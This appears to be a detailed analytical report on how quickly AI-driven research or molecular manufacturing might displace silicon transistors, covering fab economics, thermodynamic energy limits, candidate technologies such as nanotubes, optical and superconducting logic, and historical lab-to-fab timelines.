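# How quickly could advanced AI or nanofabrication displace silicon computing hardware?

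## What it would mean to displace silicon, and the argument that it could happen fast

Nearly all computers work by switching small electric currents on and off with silicon transistors. Each transistor is a sliver of silicon with a contact at each end and a third electrode, the gate, over the stretch in between, called the channel. A voltage on the gate changes how easily current flows through the channel, which turns the switch on or off. Because the gate controls the current with an electric field, the device's full name is the silicon field-effect transistor. Circuits of these transistors do a processor's arithmetic and control its memory. An H100, an AI processor from Nvidia, has about 80 billion of them, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023).

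Chipmakers build transistors on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon, in factories called fabs. Machines there lay down a film of material, print a pattern on it with light (lithography), etch away part of the film, and repeat the process for the next layer. A wafer spends months in the fab before it becomes separate chips.

The chip industry gives its manufacturing generations, or nodes, names such as 7nm, 3nm and 2nm. These names once gave the size of the smallest feature a fab could print, in nanometres (billionths of a metre), but they no longer correspond to any such measurement. If they did, moving from 12nm to 2nm would fit 36 times as many transistors into the same area. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected figures for TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced processors, which show density rising about 8.5 times, from 29 million transistors per square millimetre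 to a forecast 245 million.

Few firms can afford to make leading-edge chips. *Slowing Moore's Law*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, puts the cost of a fab at about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $3 billion in 2007. In 2017 the head of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries estimated that a 5nm fab would cost $14 to 18 billion. As the price rose, firms dropped out. Gwern reproduces a 2012 count of 20 manufacturers at the older 130nm generation and five at 22/20nm. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) describes a contest between TSMC, Intel and Samsung at 2nm.

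Most companies that design processors own no fab and pay a contract chipmaker to make their chips. The ten largest such chipmakers had combined sales of nearly $53.49 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). TSMC alone had about $40.2 billion in sales that quarter, or 72.5% of the market, according to Focus Taiwan's report on the same research. In the previous quarter, Samsung had 7% and the Chinese firm SMIC 5%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share*. These shares exclude companies that make chips of their own design. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, uses a broader count that includes many of them and expects TSMC to have 44% in 2026.

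Know-how is a barrier as well as money. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the chip industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the fabs, because so much of the craft is in the heads of people who know one machine and its settings.

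### What counts as displacement

Displacement means that another kind of hardware, instead of silicon transistors, provides most computing capacity, the amount of work that hardware can do per second. This report measures capacity because a count of chips would give the controller in a washing machine the same weight as an H100.

"Another kind of hardware" needs a more careful definition, because hardware can change to three degrees. The smallest change is a new material inside a chip made in a silicon fab. Hafnium oxide, for example, entered mass production in 2007 as the insulating layer under the gate. Current still flowed through a silicon channel, so the new material improved the silicon transistor rather than displacing it.

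A deeper change would be to replace the silicon transistor with a new kind of switching device, still made with the chip industry's own tools. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders favour the tunnel field-effect transistor, partly because fabs could make it with their existing process. It can switch on a smaller change of voltage than an ordinary transistor needs.

The deepest form of displacement would be a move to hardware made without a fab. This could include computers built from DNA. It would also include the end state that Cotra sketched in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in which AI runs inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

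Displacement could also be dated by any of three milestones. First, new hardware makes up most of the computing capacity shipped in a year. Later, it makes up most of the installed stock, meaning all the computing hardware in use. Last, if ever, production of silicon chips ends. The time between the first two milestones depends on how much new capacity ships. If a new industry ships more capacity in one year than all the world's silicon provides, it passes both in that year, even if every old machine stays in use. The end of silicon production could still come decades later, because cheap chips from old fabs will remain good enough for products such as washing machines.

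In AI, graphics processors such as Nvidia's have taken over work that general-purpose processors used to do. That transformed the industry, but it isn't displacement under this definition, because both kinds of chip use the same silicon switches in different arrangements. According to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*, TSMC's advanced manufacturing generations underlie Nvidia's graphics processors as well as AMD's and Apple's general-purpose processors.

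Whether a chip with a layer of carbon nanotube transistors on a silicon wafer counts as displacing silicon depends on which transistors do most of the computing. (A carbon nanotube is a rolled-up sheet of carbon atoms about a nanometre wide, and it can serve as a transistor's channel.) The silicon in the wafer doesn't decide the matter, because a wafer can be just a support. If the nanotube layer does most of the computing, such chips would displace the silicon transistor once they made up most shipments, though the fabs would stay in use. If silicon transistors underneath do most of the computing, the nanotubes would supplement silicon rather than displace it.

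An optical processor, which computes with light, is the hardest of the three to classify. Suppose light performs nearly all the multiplications in an AI model while silicon circuits feed in the data, read out the results and run the memory. Measured by share of operations, light has displaced silicon for that kind of work, at the depth of a new device. But every optical processor still needs silicon chips, so if optical processors sold well, silicon fabs could end up making more chips than before.

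### The fast argument in four premises

The claim that advanced AI could soon make silicon obsolete is part of a broader argument about what happens after AI automates AI research. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay by JS Denain and Anson Ho, divides that argument into two parts. The first is that AI systems would quickly become far more capable than human experts, which Denain and Ho find quite plausible. The second is that enough such systems could build radical new technologies within a couple of years. On the second part, they complain that hardly anyone has examined how hard a particular technology is to build.

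For computing hardware, the neglected half comes down to four premises:

1. Hardware much better than silicon's is physically possible.
2. Advanced AI, or molecular manufacturing, can develop it quickly. (Molecular manufacturing is the proposed building of products by guiding molecules into place with atomic precision, using machines that are themselves molecular in scale.)
3. Production of the new hardware can grow quickly to world scale.
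4. The new hardware then replaces or swamps the old stock quickly.

The argument needs all four, and support for one is easily mistaken for support for the next. The Epoch AI essay describes how Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. He was right, and the first rocket reached space 41 years later. The essay uses this story to defend such calculations, and acknowledges choosing successful examples, but the story also shows that proving something is possible gives little indication of when it will happen.

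The premise about physical possibility is true or false and takes no time. The other three describe stages, and the time for the whole is roughly their sum:

total time ≈ development + growth of production + replacement − overlap

Development, production growth and replacement can overlap. A confident firm can build a factory before its engineers finish the design, and replacement begins with the first shipments, while production is still growing. Even so, the total time cannot be shorter than the longest stage. In a hypothetical case where development takes five years, growth four and replacement three, with no overlap, the total is twelve years. If AI makes development ten times faster and changes nothing else, the total falls to seven and a half years. Making development instantaneous would save only another six months.

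The growth stage has to end with production at a very large scale. TSMC has raised its target for 3nm alone to 165,000 wafers a month, according to Zeng. A rival technology that performs ten times better per unit of area would still have to produce the equivalent of 16,500 wafers a month to match this one generation of chips from one company.

Someone who doubts the conclusion might multiply the probabilities of the four premises and get a small number. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who multiply ten such steps in their own forecast of AI, concede that this kind of calculation is almost bound to produce low odds. They answer that each probability must assume that the earlier steps have already happened. This correction matters a good deal for the fast argument because its premises depend on one another. AI systems able to invent a new kind of computer in a year could presumably help run its factories,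 and a molecular machine that can copy itself would settle much of the question about growth as soon as it worked.

### How far opinions differ

Cotra is near the fast end of the range. In a forecast that Epoch AI quoted in July 2026, she starts with a vast population of superhuman AI agents and expects them to develop molecular nanotechnology, the technology behind molecular manufacturing, after a year or two. Another essay, *The future will be weirder than that*, allows about five years. It argues that 500 more years of human progress would surely produce the technology and that superhuman AI might work a hundred times faster. The five-year figure follows only if everything involved, including experiments and construction, goes a hundred times faster. Lee, in the debate with Cotra, agrees that enough smart AI would probably find some route around today's machines, but thinks it could plausibly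 take decades. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give about a 0.3% chance that a successor to the transistor will be the base for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043. By AGI they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

These numbers are estimates of different things, so one could hold both views without contradiction. Cotra forecasts how long invention would take once superhuman AI exists, whenever that may be. Her forecast gives no date for when new hardware would make up most shipments, let alone most of the stock. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders fix a calendar year and ask whether new hardware will have spread across the world in time to run AGI, so the hardware has to come first. They and Cotra do disagree about how much AI would help. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect early forms of AGI to run into exactly the same difficulties in hardware research as people do, while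 Cotra expects systems that invent radically faster than people can.

### What depends on the answer

Forecasts of AI progress usually assume that computing hardware will still come from fabs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explicitly assume that any AGI by 2043 will almost certainly run on transistors from capital-intensive fabs. They therefore expect computing per dollar to improve by a factor of 10 to 100, but estimate that the cost of running a human-equivalent AI has to fall about 100,000-fold. More efficient software would have to make up the difference. They also note that a completely different basis for computing could remove these constraints, so their pessimism about AGI depends partly on their pessimism about displacing silicon. Cotra, though confident about nanotechnology, also names TSMC as the current bottleneck for AI companies.

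Displacing silicon would also matter for regulation. *Slowing Moore's Law*, most of whose figures date from about 2012, argues that states could hold back computing by controlling fabs. Gwern's immediate concern was brain emulation, which means simulating a human brain on a computer. This would need enormous computing power and therefore further progress in chips, which depends on mass production in a small number of fabs. A competitive fab would be hard to hide, since it may draw 60 megawatts and needs special construction and a lot of water. Many small workshops couldn't take over the work because the economies of scale are so large. Fabs are also easily disrupted. In 2010, a power interruption of about 0.07 seconds at one Toshiba plant cut that quarter's world output of flash memory by an estimated 7.5%.

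Gwern quotes an earlier proposal by Berglas, who wanted governments to outlaw the production of faster chips, much as they control nuclear fuel. Berglas later abandoned the idea as unworkable. Gwern also doubts that China would join such a scheme, and rules out military attacks on fabs for this purpose. These doubts are about political will, while the factual part of the case, that a handful of companies make the most important chips, has grown stronger since 2012.

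A policy that controls computing hardware by inspecting chip factories would survive a change of device. If TSMC made nanotube processors instead of silicon ones, a government would still know where to send its inspectors. The policy could fail if hardware were made by other means, especially by small machines that build more of themselves from common materials. A regulator with authority over every fab on Earth would then have no control over the places where the new hardware was made.

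## How much better than silicon computing hardware could be, and what might replace it

Hardware could become faster, denser, cheaper or more energy-efficient. Estimates of its headroom, the factor by which it could still improve before reaching physical limits, usually concern energy use, because thermodynamics sets a firm minimum for it. Energy use also constrains the other qualities. For example, today's transistors could switch much faster, but the chip would overheat, as Etiemble explains in *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022).

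### The least energy that erasing a bit can cost

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off heat when it erases information. A memory made of one gas molecule in a box shows why. A partition divides the box in half, and the memory holds a 0 if the molecule is on the left and a 1 if it is on the right. To erase the bit, a machine must bring the molecule to the left half regardless of where it started. It can do this by removing the partition and slowly pushing in a piston from the right until only the left half remains.

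The molecule bounces off the piston and so exerts an average pressure of kT/V. Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature and V is the volume. Squeezing the gas from the full volume V₀ to half of it takes this much work:

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV, from V₀/2 to V₀, = kT ln 2

At constant temperature the molecule has the same energy at the end as at the start, so all the work leaves the box as heat. No other machine could erase the bit with less heat. Erasure restricts the molecule to one half of the box when it could have been in either, which lowers the entropy of the memory by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least that much entropy, so they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat.

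At 300 kelvin (27 °C), the Landauer limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Experiments have come close to it with logic structures made of tiny magnets, according to the survey *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020).

AI chips operate far above the Landauer limit. NVIDIA gives specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin processors, which are now in production. At peak speed the site performs 7 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. One hundred megawatts is 10⁸ joules per second, so each operation uses 10⁸ ÷ (7 × 10²⁰) = 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, enough to erase about 50 million bits at the Landauer limit.

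But an operation erases more than one bit. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, note that an 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it loses eight bits. They add a little for intermediate steps and round to ten. Ten erasures require 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, which leaves a gap of about 5 million times, or 6.7 orders of magnitude.

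### Errors, wires and memory

Part of the gap exists because switches have to be reliable. A switch holds its bit behind an energy barrier, and random thermal motion sometimes carries the bit over it. For a barrier of height E, the chance of this is roughly e^(−E/kT). If the barrier were only kT ln 2 high, the chance would be one half, and the switch could not hold its bit reliably.

Real chips need far better odds. The 80 billion transistors of an H100 run on a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch at each tick, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. Keeping it to one thermal error a day takes a barrier of about 55 kT, or 80 times the Landauer limit. This agrees with Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, who allow one to two orders of magnitude for reliability. (CMOS is the standard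 way of pairing silicon transistors in circuits.)

Some computations could tolerate more errors. Gammaitoni (2011) showed in *Beating the Landauer's limit by trading energy with uncertainty* that a switch can use less than kT ln 2 if its two states become harder to tell apart. The saving is modest, since by the entropy accounting above, an erasure that leaves the wrong value one time in ten still requires 53% of the limit.

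Wires waste much more energy. To send a signal, a chip has to charge a wire, which takes ½CV² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. Wires on chips have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, so charging one centimetre at today's 0.7 volts takes about 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 170 million times the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues found the same capacitance in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. Making a wire thinner raises its resistance by more than it lowers its capacitance, so signals slow down. Better insulation between wires could reduce the capacitance by a factor of four at most.

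Memory is a special case of the same problem, since it uses most of its energy to move data. Fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules in the same study, so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. An arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers takes about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. A chip that fetched a new number for every operation would use over 500 times as much energy on fetching as on arithmetic, so AI chips are designed to reuse each fetched number many times.

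### The 60-millivolt limit on switching

The energy needed to charge a wire falls with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage would cut the energy to a quarter. But at half the voltage, a transistor would no longer turn off properly.

Electrons at the transistor's entrance have a range of thermal energies, with exponentially fewer at higher energies. When the transistor is off, a barrier in the channel stops all but the most energetic. A gate voltage V lowers that barrier by qV, where q is the charge of an electron, and the current rises by a factor of e^(qV/kT). To multiply the current by ten, the gate therefore needs:

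V = (kT/q) × ln 10 = 25.9 mV × 2.30 ≈ 60 mV

Engineers call this 60 millivolts per decade, a decade being a factor of ten in current. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (Bharadwaj, Thovelil and colleagues, 2025), a review of nanotube transistors, gives the full formula, which multiplies this value by (1 + C_dep/C_ox). The ratio C_dep/C_ox measures how strongly the body of the transistor controls the channel relative to the gate. It can shrink towards zero but never below it, so a better gate can bring the result close to 60 millivolts per decade but not below that.

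A switch whose "on" current is 100,000 times its "off" current needs a voltage swing of at least 300 millivolts. Theorists have calculated that a transistor can switch with a supply of only 36 millivolts, but its "on" current is then just four times its "off" current. Ho and colleagues think correcting errors would use up whatever energy such a circuit saved. They cite simulations in which the best voltage is about 200 millivolts, because at lower voltages circuits run slowly and leak too much current while they work. They also cite another analysis that puts the practical minimum at 500 millivolts.

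Replacing silicon with another material does not remove this limit, because it comes from the heat of the electrons. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparison, the best silicon transistors need 65 to 70 millivolts per decade, a single layer of molybdenum disulphide about 65, and carbon nanotubes 73 to 94. Getting below 60 at room temperature takes a different mechanism. The tunnel transistor, for instance, lets in electrons from a narrow band of energies by quantum tunnelling, which excludes the hot ones. Some nanotube transistors with an electron source called a Dirac source have also gone below 60.

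### How much headroom is left

The most widely used estimates come from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that chip technology could improve by about two orders of magnitude within the present paradigm, and by about six in total if it approaches the Landauer limit. It suggests that reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further. The calculations are in the note by Davidson and colleagues, who call it rough and ask for feedback.

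The figure of two orders of magnitude comes from Ho and colleagues. They modelled the energy of a 4-bit operation as the energy needed to switch transistors plus the energy needed to charge wires. They assumed 30 to 3,000 switches per operation, each using 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and also assumed ranges for the length, capacitance and voltage of the wires. They drew many random values from these ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, which is 207 times better than the H100 after adjustment for 16-bit numbers. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so an improvement of 40-fold or 1,000-fold would be unsurprising.

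The total of six depends on the Landauer calculation above and is sensitive to how one counts erased bits. An ordinary multiplier loses information at every stage, not just at the end. The 4-bit design that Ho and colleagues use has 16 AND gates, which turn two bits into one, and eight full adders, which turn three bits into two. It also has four half adders, which lose less. Together these gates lose at least about 24 bits, while the counting method of Davidson and colleagues would give about five. The table applies the different assumptions to 4-bit operations.

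| Case | Joules per 4-bit operation | Improvement on Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin data centre at peak speed | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 340 |
| Ho and colleagues, every input at its most favourable | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | about 70,000 |
| 24 erased bits at the Landauer limit | 7 × 10⁻²⁰ | about 1 million |

Forethought's estimate for the present paradigm holds up. The newer chips leave room for improvement by a factor of about 340 for 4-bit numbers and 180 for 16-bit numbers. Both factors slightly overstate what remains for the chip itself, because the Rubin figure covers a whole site and the limit covers only a processor. Ho and colleagues mistakenly give the Landauer limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but the error doesn't matter when the ranges are this wide.

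Six orders of magnitude is the correct physical limit, but a chip of conventional design could not reach it. If the chip discards its barrier energy at each switch, the need for reliability alone removes one or two of the six. The remaining four or five are about the same as the most favourable case in the table. Reaching all six would require a computer that recovers most of the energy it puts into each bit.

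Silicon itself can provide the first two orders of magnitude of improvement in energy efficiency. According to Ho and colleagues, the energy efficiency of AI chips has recently doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years. A competing technology that arrives midway through that period has to beat the silicon chips available then.

Energy savings also matter less to a buyer than they seem to. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and five years of electricity for it at American industrial prices cost about $3,000. A chip that cost the same but used no energy would have saved its owner 9% of the combined cost. But much of the H100's price is the seller's markup, and Ho and colleagues note that the cost of electricity is becoming comparable to the cost of manufacture. Efficiency also matters more where power is scarce, because a site limited to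 100 megawatts can do 200 times as much work with chips that are 200 times more efficient.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's argument applies only to erasure, so a computer that never erases anything could in principle use less energy than the limit allows for ordinary logic. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), this is the only way around the limit, and there is no known fundamental minimum for the energy such a computation needs.

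One requirement of reversible computing is that each step's inputs can be worked out from its outputs. An AND gate isn't reversible, because three different pairs of inputs give an output of 0. A reversible gate keeps extra output bits that distinguish between such inputs. These bits accumulate, and erasing them would dissipate the energy that reversible computing is meant to save. The machine instead copies its answer and runs the whole computation backwards to restore the starting state, which roughly doubles the number of steps.

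The other condition is that the circuit must charge its wires gradually, which is called adiabatic charging, and then recover the charge and use it again. When a circuit suddenly connects a wire of capacitance C to a fixed voltage V, it loses ½CV² as heat, however good the conductor. If the voltage instead rises gradually over a time τ, the loss is about (RC/τ) × CV², where R is the resistance and RC is the wire's natural charging time. With τ equal to 200 RC, the loss is 1% of the loss from sudden charging.

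A reversible chip therefore saves energy by running more slowly. If it ran at half the speed of an ordinary chip, the owner would need two to do the same work. At H100 prices, the second chip would cost an extra $30,000, and the electricity saved would be worth at most the $3,000 that one ordinary chip uses in five years. Reversible chips could make more financial sense if chips became very cheap or electricity very expensive. The essay *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* describes reversible computing as interesting for use in space, where energy is expensive and heat is hard to remove, but much less so on Earth.

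### Cannell and his critics

Jacob Cannell, who runs a marketplace for renting graphics processors, doubts that much of the theoretical room for improvement is usable. In essays and debates on the forum LessWrong in 2022 and 2023, he argued against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects that a machine slightly cleverer than people could soon make itself vastly cleverer. Cannell argued that this would require efficiency to improve by many orders of magnitude, and that hardware could not provide such gains. In his view, evolution has already brought the brain close to the practical limits, and chips are approaching the same limits. He thought the energy a switch uses was less than "multiple" orders of magnitude above the smallest workable value. He expected brain-like chips to bring fairly small gains for a lot of effort, and he thought reversible computing was almost impossibly hard.

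His case depends on counting energy requirements beyond the Landauer limit. He held that a reliable bit requires about one electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and that moving a bit takes more energy for every nanometre it travels. One electronvolt is close to the energy barrier of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules that an H100 would need to keep thermal errors to one a day.

DaemonicSigil, a pseudonymous critic, objected that these are not thermodynamic limits. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine can raise and lower the barrier and recover most of the energy. No law of physics sets a minimum energy for moving a bit one nanometre, either. Ho and colleagues agree in principle that the barrier energy can be recovered. They count it as lost only because present chips lose it, and they leave adiabatic designs out of their estimate.

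Both sides agree that refrigerating a computer would not lower the minimum total energy it needs. The Landauer limit falls with temperature, but a refrigerator has to pump the computer's heat back up to room temperature, and even a perfect one would use as much energy doing this as the lower limit saves. Cooling would help only in a naturally cold place such as deep space.

Other critics cared less about the physics. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that a superintelligent AI could build a computer the size of a factory, whatever its efficiency. On this view, the cost of computing is what matters, and Earth has the energy and materials for far more computing. Cannell replied that the world can't quickly make many times more chips. The disagreement then becomes about how quickly production can grow rather than how much hardware could improve.

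The narrower claims are about physics: erasing a bit dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy, a reliable bit needs a barrier of some tens of kT, and a transistor that relies on thermal electrons needs at least 60 millivolts per decade of current. Neither side has a reason to dispute these. Whether a chip must dissipate its barrier energy, how much energy its wires use and how hard reversible computing would be are engineering questions. Cannell's claims about them may hold for decades without being laws of nature.

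His claim about present switches looks too pessimistic even as a claim about engineering. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, the most energy-efficient gates use about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, some 400 times the energy barrier needed for reliable operation. His view of whole chips of conventional design is better supported, with a central estimate of a factor of a few hundred. Etiemble repeats two lessons from Paolo Gargini, who chaired the chip industry's roadmap: engineers have always overcome the engineering limits that others predicted, but it would be a mistake to think that no fundamental limits exist.

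### Transistors from other materials

Etiemble concludes from the history of electronics that a new technology must perform at least ten times better than the dominant one to replace it. His main example is the bipolar transistor, which computers used before today's field-effect type. Bipolar circuits were fast, and the Cray-1 supercomputer of 1975 still relied on them, but they drew current even when idle and were harder to pack together. Once field-effect circuits matured, they replaced bipolar ones. Both types were made of silicon, so even this change did not displace silicon wafers.

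Carbon nanotubes are the best-developed alternative to silicon for the transistor channel. In a nanotube transistor, a row of parallel tubes carries the current from one contact to the other. Electrons enter the tubes about four times as fast as they enter a silicon channel, according to Bharadwaj and colleagues, and can cross the whole channel without scattering. In 2023 Peking University reported aligned nanotube transistors that outperformed 10nm-generation silicon transistors.

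More recent work has focused on building good circuits from good transistors. TrendForce reports that a team led by Xuelei Liang at Peking University made the first logic circuits that consist entirely of stacked nanotube transistors. Logic circuits need two types of transistor, one that conducts when the gate voltage is high and one that conducts when it is low, and stacking one type above the other saves area. *Boosting carbon nanotube transistors through γ-ray irradiation* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the imperfect boundary between the tubes and the insulating layer, which weakens the gate's control and lets current leak.

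These circuits are still small. The largest nanotube processor that Bharadwaj and colleagues describe, RV16X-NANO, has just over 14,000 transistors, and an H100 has more than five million times as many. One reason is that about a third of nanotubes grow as metals, which the gate cannot switch off. Sorting can reduce this to one metallic tube in 10,000, but a logic cell with 200 tubes then still has a 2% chance (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰) of containing at least one. In a chip with a billion such cells, 20 million would have a metallic tube. Designers can arrange the gates so that most of these tubes do no harm, which is why RV16X-NANO worked. Engineers also know too little about how the transistors age under voltage and heat.

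Nanotube transistors have to be made in a fab, but an existing fab can make them. A commercial silicon foundry has already done so with its standard tools. Because the process stays below 400 °C, a fab can also add a nanotube layer on top of finished silicon circuits without damaging them. Bharadwaj and colleagues expect nanotubes to be added to silicon in this way before they replace any of it.

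Two-dimensional materials apply the same idea to sheets instead of tubes. A layer of molybdenum disulphide is three atoms thick, so the gate controls all of it, and laboratory devices have worked with gates only 1 nanometre long. In silicon channels shorter than about 5 nanometres, by contrast, electrons begin to tunnel through the barrier that should stop them. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that miniaturisation will probably stop by the time the key dimensions of transistors reach 0.7 nanometres.

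In April 2025 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a 32-bit processor with 5,900 transistors made from sheets of molybdenum disulphide. It ran at kilohertz speeds, about a million times slower than ordinary processors. Electrons enter the sheets at about a third of the speed at which they enter silicon, and good metal contacts are hard to attach. Making these chips also requires a fab's lithography and deposition tools.

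The known advantages of both materials amount to a few times silicon's performance, and the wires between the transistors would be no better than before. This falls short of Etiemble's factor of ten unless the thin layers make it possible to stack many more transistors.

### Light, superconductors and noise

Optical processors can move data with less energy than electrical wires need. They encode numbers in the brightness of light, multiply by dimming the light by a set amount, and add by combining beams on a detector. Light does not have to charge the channel it travels through, so sending data farther takes little extra energy, and one channel can carry many colours at once. For this reason, *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* presents optical computing as the most promising contender.

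The American company Lightmatter published measurements of an optical AI processor in April 2025. The processor performed 65.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format on about 80 watts, and ran standard language and image models. That is 1.2 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation, roughly twice what the Rubin data centre needs for 16-bit arithmetic. The comparison is loose, because the number formats differ and the Rubin figure is a peak rate, but it shows no sign of a tenfold advantage yet. Light's wavelength makes optical components much larger than transistors. They also lack a good way to store data, and each conversion between light and electric signals uses energy. Fabs make both the optical parts and the electronic chips that go with them.

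Superconducting logic uses metals that lose all electrical resistance near absolute zero. Its switch, the Josephson junction, is a thin barrier between two superconductors and can pass on a bit as a tiny pulse of magnetic flux. The best-known demonstration is a 4-bit processor that researchers at Yokohama National University described in 2020. It has about 20,000 junctions, each of which uses about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules each time it switches.

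That is half the Landauer limit at room temperature, but well above the limit at 4 kelvin, the chip's operating temperature. A perfect refrigerator would need about 70 joules to remove one joule of heat at that temperature, and real ones need closer to 1,000. Even with cooling included, the Yokohama group calculated an energy advantage of about 80 times over conventional chips. The technology lacks dense memory, and its junctions are far larger than modern transistors. Making the chips requires the chip industry's methods of patterning thin films, but with different metals and much larger features than a leading-edge silicon fab produces.

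In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing tested a reversible chip made with an ordinary silicon process. A resonant circuit in the chip moved charge back and forth, and Vaire reported that it recovered part of the energy. The savings so far are far less than tenfold. Designers still need an efficient resonator that can drive a large processor, along with circuits and software that keep the information each step would normally discard. Reversible chips can be made in a silicon fab with silicon transistors.

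Analogue chips give up exact digital arithmetic. In one common design, each memory cell stores a number as an electrical conductance. Applying a voltage across the cell performs a multiplication, because the resulting current equals voltage times conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add together. The stored numbers stay in the memory, so the chip doesn't spend time and energy fetching them. Noise and differences between cells usually limit the precision. In October 2025 a group at Peking University reported a way to correct the errors step by step, and used it to invert 16-by-16 matrices with 24-bit precision, though matrices in AI models have thousands of rows.

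Thermodynamic chips use random fluctuations in their circuits to produce samples that a digital processor would have to calculate. A programmer sets how likely each pattern is. The American start-up Extropic claimed in October 2025 that such a chip could generate simple images with about one ten-thousandth of the energy a graphics processor uses. The estimate came from simulating a future chip on a small test problem. Thermodynamic chips would also help only with work that consists of sampling, and most current AI models do a different kind of work. Both analogue and thermodynamic chips are made in silicon fabs.

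Quantum computers don't belong among these candidates. They could be enormously faster for some problems, such as factoring large numbers, but offer little speed-up for most others. Etiemble therefore expects them to work alongside ordinary processors.

### Compatibility and displacement

The candidates that could spread fastest would leave the most silicon in use.

| Candidate | Does it need a fab? | Work left for silicon transistors |
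|---|---|---|
| Nanotubes and two-dimensional materials | Yes, with added steps | Circuits in the lower layers, at least at first |
| Optical processors | Yes | Control, memory and conversion of signals |
| Superconducting logic | Yes, with other metals and coarser patterns | Control and bulk memory outside the refrigerator |
| Reversible chips | Yes, an ordinary one | All of it |
| Analogue and thermodynamic chips | Yes | Control and conversion, and in some designs all of it |

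The reason is economic. An existing fab already has tools, staff and customers, so it can add a nanotube layer for much less than a new kind of factory would cost. It can also sell the first, imperfect version, because the silicon underneath still performs most of the chip's functions. But this arrangement also allows silicon transistors to remain in use for every task they do well.

Reversible computing is the only candidate here that could in principle go below the Landauer limit at room temperature. It might work with silicon transistors, so the largest gains in efficiency may not require replacing silicon. Superconducting logic, by contrast, would replace the silicon processor, but it would need a new memory technology and a refrigerator in every installation.

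Only hardware that needs no fab would break this pattern. One example is the mechanical computer made of molecular parts that the engineer Eric Drexler proposed. Such computers could replace silicon entirely, but no existing factory could make the first one.

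## How long new chip technologies have taken to reach mass production

Most of the candidates to succeed the silicon transistor already work in the laboratory. The remaining wait is the lab-to-fab time, the years between the first laboratory prototype of a device or process and its high-volume manufacture. In a 2023 forecast, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make the fullest historical case that this takes many years. Sanders wrote his doctoral thesis on possible successors to the transistor, then advised the heads of chip companies on research, and was working at OpenAI when he and Allyn-Feuer wrote the forecast.

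### Six improvements and their dates

Their evidence is a list of six improvements that chipmakers brought into production between 2003 and 2022.

| Improvement | What it does | First prototype | High-volume production | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion lithography | Puts water between lens and wafer, so that light prints finer lines | 1989 | 2007 | about 18 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | Prints with light of a much shorter wavelength | Company investment from the early 1990s; ASML prototype in 2006 | 2020 | about 25 |
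| Strained silicon | Stretches or squeezes the crystal, so that current flows more easily | 1991–92 | 2003 | about 12 |
| Hafnium oxide gates | Replace the insulating layer under the gate with one that leaks less | 1967 | 2007 | about 40 |
| Tri-gate transistor | Wraps the gate around three sides of a raised fin of silicon | 1987 | 2011 | about 24 |
| Gate-all-around transistor | Surrounds the channel with the gate on every side | 1988 | 2022 | about 34 |

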